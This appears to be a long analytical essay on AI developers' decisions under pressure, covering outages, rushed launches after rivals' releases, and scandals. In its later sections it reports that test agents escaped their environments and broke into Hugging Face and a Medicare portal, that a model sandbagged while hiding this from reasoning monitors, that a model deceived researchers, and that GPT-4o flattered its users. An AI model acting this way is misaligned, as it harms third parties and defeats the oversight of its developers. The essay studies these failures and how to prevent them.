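When the service returns, customers stop complaining and tired engineers want to close the incident so they can sleep. That rest matters if another outage may follow soon. OpenAI's outage on 25 July 2026 was its fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

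That outage also shows that a problem can return after engineers fix it. OpenAI (2026) reported that its engineers reversed a faulty configuration by about 2:50 in the morning and tried to block it from returning. Because of a bug, the block did not work. An automated system reinstalled the configuration, and the service failed again at 4:24. Similarly, on 2 March 2026, Anthropic announced a fix and then said six minutes later that it was still implementing one (*Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). Users notice a repeated outage, but they probably would not notice if a filter failed again.

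Google's engineers resisted the pressure to hurry after a power failure at a British data centre in October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reported that many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed time to recover. Although power had returned, the engineers held back services that would have made the problem worse. They began gradually readmitting customers' traffic more than three hours later. So engineers can keep a service down for hours when they see a good reason to. But lost data would have hurt Google's own customers, who would soon have complained, whereas a missing safety filter at an AI developer may harm strangers who never learn of the outage.

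The check need not take long. Engineers can send every server a few requests that the filter should block, and see whether it blocks them. The check should cover every server because Knight's trouble began with one that somebody missed. Someone who did not make the repair should run the check, because whoever made it has more reason to believe that it worked. Any bypass should also expire automatically, in case everyone forgets about it.

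If the developer recorded the requests it served without the filter, it can run the repaired filter over them. This may identify accounts to suspend and people to warn. It will also show how many harmful answers the bypass allowed, which the engineers could only guess when they approved the bypass.

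## Deciding after a competitor's release

A rival's release of a better model doesn't change how safe a developer's own upcoming model is, but it gives the developer more to lose by delaying the launch. Customers may try the rival's product and stay with it, and investors may start to ask questions.

These are real costs, and the hard part is judging how much testing they justify giving up.

### What another week of testing is worth

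Suppose staff think there is a 5% chance that a new model has a severe fault nobody has noticed, and that another week of testing would find 60% of such faults. The extra week then has a 3% chance of preventing harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm from releasing a faulty model exceeds about 33 times the loss from a week's delay. If a repair takes four more weeks, this threshold rises only to about 37 times, because there is only a 3% chance that the developer will need those weeks.

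Each week of checking that turns up no faults makes it less likely that any remain, so the next week of checking is worth less. The table ignores repair time and assumes that each week of checking uncovers 60% of the remaining faults.

| Week of testing | Chance of a fault beforehand | Chance the week finds it | Harm that justifies the week, if delay costs $10 million | The same, if delay costs $30 million |
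|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3% | $330 million | $1 billion |
| Second | 2.1% | 1.2% | $810 million | $2.4 billion |
| Third | 0.8% | 0.5% | $2 billion | $6 billion |

If a severe fault would do $1.5 billion of harm and each week of delay costs $10 million, the developer should test for two weeks. If a rival's release raises the cost of delay to $30 million a week, the developer should test for one week. Skipping the tests would be reasonable only if staff put the chance of a fault below 3.3%, and the rival's release is no reason to lower their estimate that far.

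A rival's release can also change a developer's estimates of how likely a fault is and how much harm it would add. If the rival's safety report describes an attack that works on similar models, the developer's own model is more likely to have a fault. If the rival's model already gives criminals the same dangerous help, a second model that does so may add less harm. Some developers have written this argument into their safety frameworks, but it does not apply to a fault found only in the developer's own model.

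A developer's estimates of risk will be imprecise, but it can write them down before a rival launches anything and review them afterwards. If the estimated chance of a fault has fallen without any new tests, pressure is a likely explanation.

### Google's "code red" and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Google had its own chatbot but had not released it. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched a few months later. He said the product "still had a lot of issues at that time".

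Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. When the press noticed, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

None of this proves that Google lowered its standards, since it had been building chatbots for years and could have had one nearly ready. What it told its staff is better evidence. Nico Grant reported in *The New York Times* in January 2023 that Google had discussed "recalibrating" the level of risk it would accept in an internal presentation, and that it had created a faster process for fairness and ethics reviews.

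That April, Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, had told reviewers in December that faster releases might require compromises. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. Her reviewers later concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and according to Bloomberg she overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

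This is unusually good evidence of a lowered standard, because the same company announced a different threshold within weeks of a rival's launch. But ChatGPT also provided new evidence about what people would accept. Pichai explained Google's earlier caution partly by what people would have accepted from Google, and millions of people had just shown that they would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes. That was a fair reason to relax a standard for accuracy, but a much weaker reason to release a chatbot that, according to Bloomberg's sources, gave dangerous advice about scuba diving. Bloomberg's account came from current and former employees, so it has the usual bias of leaks.

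Haste is a poor explanation for Google's later embarrassments. Its Gemini model produced historically absurd pictures in early 2024, and its search engine recommended glue as a pizza topping that spring, more than a year after the code red. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) traces the pictures to an attempt to make the model less likely to produce toxic images, so a safety measure caused that problem.

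### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in *The Washington Post* that July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first, and that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

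Deepa Seetharaman added in *The Wall Street Journal* in September that staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day, and had no time to double-check their results. According to her sources, a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August safety report had rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, a level at which the company's rules permitted release.

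There is strong evidence that the company moved quickly, and both newspapers' sources agree on it. It is harder to say whether the standard fell. If the published rating is right, GPT-4o stayed within the written limit. But a limit does little good if the testers have no time to find out whether a model exceeds it. In the earlier example, a week of testing that finds 60% of faults leaves a 2.1% chance of a fault after a clean result. If tired staff find only 30%, that chance rises to 3.6%, and the company is accepting weaker evidence of safety even though its written rules are the same.

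Managers who plan a release party before safety testing is finished probably expect the tests to confirm a decision they have already made. That expectation shifts the burden of proof to the people with doubts. But companies also book venues for events they are prepared to cancel, so an early booking doesn't prove that the decision was already made.

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times*, based on accounts from eight people, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, whereas some testers of its new model o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

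Automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, so the number of days is a crude measure of how carefully a company tests. But automated tests mostly look for problems someone has already thought of. The tester's recollection of GPT-4 suggests that some problems take time to find because people first have to learn what to look for. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

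The *Financial Times* report describes a two-year trend that no single release by a rival explains. It is evidence of constant competition, which can lower standards without any crisis. GPT-4o is the better example of acute pressure because OpenAI was trying to release it before Google's conference, although it had known the conference date for months.

### OpenAI's eight-week "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it scored higher than OpenAI's best models on tests of reasoning and coding. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff.

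The memo moved people and money towards ChatGPT. According to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*, Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and planned a daily call for those responsible for improving the chatbot. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and autonomous AI agents. Kahn and colleagues report that the emergency was planned to last eight weeks, longer than earlier ones because of the holidays. It was to end in late January with a second big product update.

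Altman also wanted ChatGPT to climb LM Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman called for "better use of user signals", meaning what users' reactions show about the answers they like. Tangermann warns that this could make models more sycophantic. The warning is reasonable, because OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o only that April. But user signals can also show that an answer was wrong or unhelpful, and the phrase does not make clear how OpenAI meant to use them.

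Threat-rigidity theory predicts much of this response, since OpenAI conserved resources and concentrated on its most familiar product. The daily call could have narrowed or widened the range of people Altman heard from, depending on who joined. Postponing agents may have reduced risk for a while, because a model that acts on its own can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

Not everybody at OpenAI felt threatened. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said many businesses declare a code red from time to time to sharpen their focus, according to Fortune (2025). An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused but not panicked. But a former researcher thought that if Google's models overtook OpenAI's, OpenAI's business of selling other companies access to its models would be destroyed.

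#### The launch of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025) relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it forward to the 9th. The launch then slipped by two days.

OpenAI's executives denied that they had rushed the model. *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that they thought it wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that the model had been in the works "for many months" and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for launching that week. Selected business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which Kahn notes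 would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

The two accounts are compatible, because a company can spend months on a model and still bring its launch forward by a week or two when a rival does well. The customers' trial is some evidence against a rushed launch, but the customers may have used earlier versions and were mainly checking whether the model was good at their work.

OpenAI's safety report from the same day, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is better evidence about the standard. On most tests, the new models did as well as GPT-5.1 or better. They improved in conversations about suicide, mental health and emotional dependence, where GPT-5.1 had done worse than its predecessor. They also resisted almost all known attacks in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions. OpenAI kept the safeguards it used for models that might help someone make a biological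 weapon. The outside evaluator Apollo Research judged GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower reasoning version, unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming.

Some results were worse. When an image was missing, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to invent an answer about it, partly because some test prompts demanded an answer in a strict format. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, was easier than GPT-5.1 Instant to trick into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI blamed some of these failures on automatic grading errors, but accepted that the rest seemed to be a real decline in some cases involving illicit activity, and left the investigation for future updates. GPT-5.2 Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, though OpenAI added further safeguards in ChatGPT and found that they helped. Simo overstated the results when telling reporters that the company was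 improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety".

OpenAI launched the model with a known weakness that it had not finished investigating, which could mean that it lowered its standard. But the model still resisted these tricks better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and developers often release models that are slightly worse on one test and better on several others. A comparison with an equally small decline in a calm month would settle whether the standard fell, but OpenAI has not published one.

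In April 2026 OpenAI added a section on how well monitors can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, and in some cases it underperformed on purpose without revealing this in its reasoning. These results would have been useful before the launch. But the tests came from a 2025 paper that was very new at the time, so their absence from the original report doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI skipped them to save time.

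#### An overestimated threat

Altman soon concluded that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. If so, OpenAI overestimated the cost of delay while it was deciding when to launch. In the earlier example, a developer that believes a week costs $30 million when it really costs $10 million will give up a week of testing that it should have done. A developer can easily make this mistake in good faith, because the rival's best results appear on the first day, while it takes weeks to learn how many customers have left.

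Altman still has reasons to react early. He compares new competitors to a pandemic that a company must fight before it spreads, according to a person whom Kahn and colleagues describe as recently briefed on OpenAI's thinking. If a company waits for good data on lost customers, it may be too late to win them back. But the same reasoning also supports acting early on a hidden fault in a model, where the people harmed by a delay may not be the company's own customers or shareholders.

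OpenAI was also under heavy ordinary pressure before the emergency began. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), by a columnist who discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, reports that OpenAI was already at "code orange" in October, when the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. An executive had also said that OpenAI released its video app, Sora, with weaker copyright protections than rights holders expected because this made it more competitive. That is a plainer admission of a lowered standard than anything known about GPT-5.2, and it came before the code red. Kahn and colleagues add that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so there may have been few calm months to compare with this one.

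### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

The closest parallel in another industry is the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing developed it in response to a rival's product, it had a fatal fault, and investigators had access to the company's internal records.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering replacing its ageing 737 with an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. It also agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s, a version that Boeing's board had not yet approved. The board approved it on 30 August, and Boeing named it the 737 MAX. David Gelles, Natalie Kitroeff and colleagues reported in *The New York Times* in 2019 that Boeing had dropped the idea of a new aircraft to keep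 American's business, and that its engineers then had to produce technical drawings at about twice the normal pace.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the 737 MAX in September 2020. Some of its evidence concerns only the speed of the work, such as a conference-room clock that counted down to the programme's milestones, but other evidence concerns the standard of safety. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the new flight-control software, activated unexpectedly, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic.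 Boeing kept assuming that airline pilots would respond in about four seconds, and it did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about the test. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave it a reason to treat MCAS as a minor change.

The committee also obtained an internal survey of Boeing employees who do some of the FAA's safety work on its behalf. The survey dates from November 2016, when certification was well under way. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. AI developers rely on a similar arrangement whenever their own staff decide whether a model is safe enough, usually with no regulator overseeing them.

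These percentages do not measure the effect of competition from Airbus. The survey came more than five years after the launch decision, and without comparable figures from a calmer programme it is impossible to tell how much of the pressure was unusual. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical than the House, concluding in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

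Boeing's acute crisis lasted a few weeks in the summer of 2011. Its decision to put new engines on the 737 was not obviously bad, and Airbus had done much the same. The greater damage came from Boeing's subsequent promises to customers of a date, a price and an aircraft that needed little new training. Engineers were still under pressure to keep these promises years later, when the crisis was over. The test pilot's result in 2012 showed that the design needed to change, but changing it would have threatened all three promises.

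AI developers work on a scale of months, but a launch date can still shorten safety tests after the fear of a competitor has passed. GPT-4o's testers were under pressure because their leaders had chosen a date, whether or not anyone still feared Google. A developer can at least correct a model within days of discovering a fault, whereas airlines had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX for more than a year and a half. A hurried launch is therefore less dangerous for faults that are found quickly, but fast correction helps little with a fault that stays hidden until somebody exploits it.

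### Whether a developer can slow down alone

Executives who want to launch can also argue that waiting would achieve nothing, because their competitors would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

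Many of the people who build these models accept the argument. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). The petition, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes each company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

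The signers were an influential minority. They made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi quotes, which uses rough staff totals from LinkedIn.

Some supporters of the argument worry less about lost revenue than that a careless developer may take the lead if a careful one slows down. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear handing the lead to China. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a much weaker objection to testing one model for another week, because rivals are unlikely to change the course of AI in that time.

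Developers have slowed down on their own. In November 2026 Amodei, who had signed the petition, announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted it. Axios reports that OpenAI also paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

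These cases show that a developer can slow down alone, but not that it can do so without hurting itself. It is too early to know how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. Amodei evidently did not think one company's restraint was enough, since the essay that revealed the delay also called for guardrails on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Delaying training is also easier than holding back a finished model in the week of a rival's successful release, because customers do not notice a training delay for months.

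thezvi supports the petition but thinks developers could do more without waiting for one another. He argues that moving resources from making models more capable to making them safer would be in each company's own interest, because customers would adopt safer products more readily. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests where this is likely to be true. Competition encourages developers to repair frequent faults, such as invented facts, because these put customers off. It does little to prevent rare catastrophes, because avoiding one brings no visible advantage over a rival. Trout cites the *Washington Post* report on GPT-4o as evidence that developers neglect such risks. He works for a company that insures AI and he proposes compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

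In the example at the start of this section, a week's delay costs $10 million, a severe fault would do $500 million of harm, and the first week of testing is worth $15 million. If all of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, it should test for the week whatever its rivals do, and there is no dilemma. If only a third would, the week of testing is worth $5 million to the developer, and it will launch early even though waiting would be better overall. An agreement with rivals could solve this by lowering the cost of waiting. A law that made the developer pay for the rest of the harm could also solve it, without requiring any rival's consent.

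A company that launches early on that calculation has put its own interests first, but crisis pressure has not distorted its decision if it would have done the same in a calm month. The argument that rivals will release anyway was just as true when people agreed to a week of testing. It becomes a sign of distortion when they use it to drop the test after a competitor's launch without working out what they would now lose by waiting.

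## Deciding during a public scandal

During a public scandal, reporters, customers and governments can immediately see a company apologise or withdraw a product. They can't see whether a repair works, and they may lose interest before anybody knows. Public pressure therefore favours the decisions that look best from outside, which are sometimes also the right ones.

### Four decisions

A developer first has to contain the harm, usually before it understands the cause. Under pressure, it may stop only the harm that people have noticed. For instance, deleting a chatbot's offensive posts ends the embarrassment but doesn't prevent the model from writing more.

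The company then has to tell the people affected, and the typical distortion is to tell them late. Staw and colleagues expected threatened organisations to restrict the flow of information, and a company already in the newspapers has an obvious motive to do so. Waiting can also be reasonable, because an early statement may be wrong and announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. But these are mostly reasons to delay a public announcement. The company can still tell victims privately on the first day, say what it does not yet know, and correct itself later.

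A company in a public scandal is likely to repair the fault that caused it and leave similar faults alone. Suppose a test environment has ten weak points, and a model has a 5% chance of escaping through each one in any month. The chance of at least one escape is then about 40% a month. Repairing only the weak point reported in the newspapers lowers it to 37%, whereas repairing five of the ten lowers it to 23%, though a press release could describe both repairs in much the same way.

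Finally, the company decides when to resume. It may do so because people have stopped asking about the incident, although a quiet period is weak evidence that a repair worked. If escapes used to happen at random about once a month, 37% of months would pass without one even with no repair. Three straight quiet months would happen by luck only 5% of the time. A month in which the company has paused the work is no evidence, because a model that is not running cannot escape. To find out whether its repairs work, the company has to try to break them.

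### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI faced all of these decisions within about a week in spring 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of them. On 24 and 25 April the company released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One likely cause was a training change that rewarded answers users had given a thumbs-up, since people often like to be agreed with.

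Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

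There is no sign that a crisis forced that decision, so it reveals little about acute pressure. It does resemble the argument at Thiokol, because in both cases people with a worry they could not quantify had to argue against favourable numbers. OpenAI's numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and a flattering model will do well when users vote on it.

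OpenAI responded quickly once it could see, by Sunday 27 April, that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. It published a first explanation that week and a full account on 2 May, in which it admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it had expected the change to be subtle.

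OpenAI promised changes that covered much more than flattery. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. If OpenAI keeps to this, the burden of proof returns to the people who want to launch. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers in some cases, and notes on the known limitations of even small updates.

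The rollback may have been too narrow. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the older version was presumably sycophantic to some degree too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If his parents are right, the version OpenAI restored had a more dangerous fault than the one being publicly mocked.

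Public pressure does not always push developers toward caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested so loudly that the company promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 were more serious and harder to follow, because OpenAI often announced things weeks after they happened.

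| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the Medicare breach |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and new safeguards |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
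| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency concerned |
| 20 September | Another agent reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses again |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister makes the Medicare breach public |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | The September pause ends |

#### The summer pause

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents being tested escaped a closed environment in July and that hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

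OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI intended to release, while other research and product work continued.

OpenAI announced this pause only after it was over. A company that stopped mainly for show would more likely have announced it at the start, when Hugging Face was in the news. But the late announcement also spared OpenAI two weeks of questions about when it would resume.

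The repairs were broad, at least on paper. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It had reserved its closest monitoring for the work it considered most dangerous, but now it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. Staff were expected to stop the activity if the monitors raised a serious alarm that staff could not show to be false within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

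OpenAI's August measures also included better ways of detecting and discouraging unsafe model behaviour in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that a June alert had not stopped the evaluation. If OpenAI had been concerned only with the visible harm, it could have stopped after closing the route to Hugging Face.

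#### The September pause

The measures still failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Kahn, OpenAI admitted that the incident had "exposed a gap" in its network restrictions. The harm was apparently slight, but OpenAI stopped all research use of its most capable models. The shutdown was slow. OpenAI said it would resume training after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system further to look for others.

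This makes the summer resumption look premature in hindsight, but crisis pressure did not necessarily distort the decision. OpenAI had tested its defences before resuming, and it had kept its largest planned training run on hold. The scandal was still in the newspapers, so fading attention is a poor explanation. The testers may have missed a gap, which also happens without crisis pressure.

News reports made the September pause look more like a reaction to bad publicity than it probably was. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September, the day of the escape. If that is right, OpenAI paused training before most of the week's bad news was public.

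A company can pause training and still launch models it has already trained. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, despite its "Critical" rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and describes much stronger protections against misuse, so the launch was not obviously reckless. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed in the week before 29 September, so probably during the September pause.

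OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Gangwar relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, calls it a cancellation. Both words could fit, since a developer can abandon one version and later launch a repaired one.

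The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so holding the model back was convenient as well as cautious. But a model that deceives its testers is a good reason to cancel a launch regardless of the timing.

### Telling Australia about Medicare

OpenAI did worst at telling those affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. According to the government, the agent saw no personal information.

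About 12 weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia about the breach. It took up to eight of those weeks to find the breach, in a review covering billions of runs. After its security staff had recorded the incident, OpenAI took at least four more weeks to email an address that collects cybersecurity tips from the public. The government added its own delay. Staff at the agency noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

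Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

The scandal may have contributed to this delay, but there are more innocent explanations. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 18 August the company published a long statement about its new safeguards that stressed the importance of transparency and did not mention Australia. It would have been wrong to announce the breach publicly before telling the victim, but OpenAI had not told the victim either. It then launched its most capable model before it sent the email. No public evidence connects the launch with the delay. The staff had many incidents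 to sort through and the data were not particularly sensitive, so they may have given this one low priority.

The internal messages from those four weeks would help show whether the scandal caused the delay. So would data on how quickly OpenAI warns website owners about weaknesses its staff find in ordinary months. If that usually takes four weeks, the company's process is slow even without a scandal.

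On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notification of future breaches and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have notified the government within days. This was easier to say because Anthropic had found no such breach of its own.

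Governments sometimes want publicity delayed. In the released messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A developer that waits for a government's permission to speak could fail to warn other people at risk, such as the owner of another website with the same weakness.

### xAI and Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded very differently to a series of scandals over its chatbot Grok, which answers users in public on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, review changes to them and have staff watch the chatbot around the clock.

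In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. xAI deleted posts and temporarily restricted the chatbot's replies. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the worst of the posts. Three days later it apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had led the chatbot to imitate extreme posts by X's users. The fixes xAI had promised in May mainly targeted employees who changed the chatbot's instructions without permission, and they did not prevent the problems caused by an update that xAI had apparently approved.

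Around the end of 2025, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them. xAI answered reporters' questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that it would prevent all users from editing real people into revealing clothing. Reuters tested Grok again after the announcement and reported in early February that it still often produced sexualised pictures, even when warned that the people shown had not consented.

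These responses illustrate partial containment, narrow repairs and quick resumption better than anything OpenAI did. It is less clear whether pressure caused them. Musk had long promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so xAI may have wanted weak safeguards even without a scandal. In that case, its decisions reflected its existing priorities and were not distorted by pressure. Pressure may even have improved them, since xAI tightened its restrictions within five days as governments stepped in.

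### Learning from failure

Many people would object that scandals are among the few things that make organisations safer, and they have good evidence. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They found that failed launches improved an organisation's later performance more than successful ones did, and that the benefit lasted longer. How much an organisation learned from a failure also depended on the failure's size.

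The likely reason is that success gives people no cause to question what they are doing. In October 2002, foam came off the shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam struck Columbia. Foam loss received far more attention after the Columbia disaster than it had after the Atlantis mission.

A scandal can also change who has influence inside a company. Before it, safety staff ask for time and money to prevent something that has never happened. Once it has happened, executives can see the damage, and staff who warned them are harder to dismiss. OpenAI accepted a monitoring cost in August that would have been difficult to justify in May. If employees blame the company itself, Staw and colleagues would expect more open dissent, which could bring out information that a confident leadership had ignored. Outsiders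 also start to investigate.

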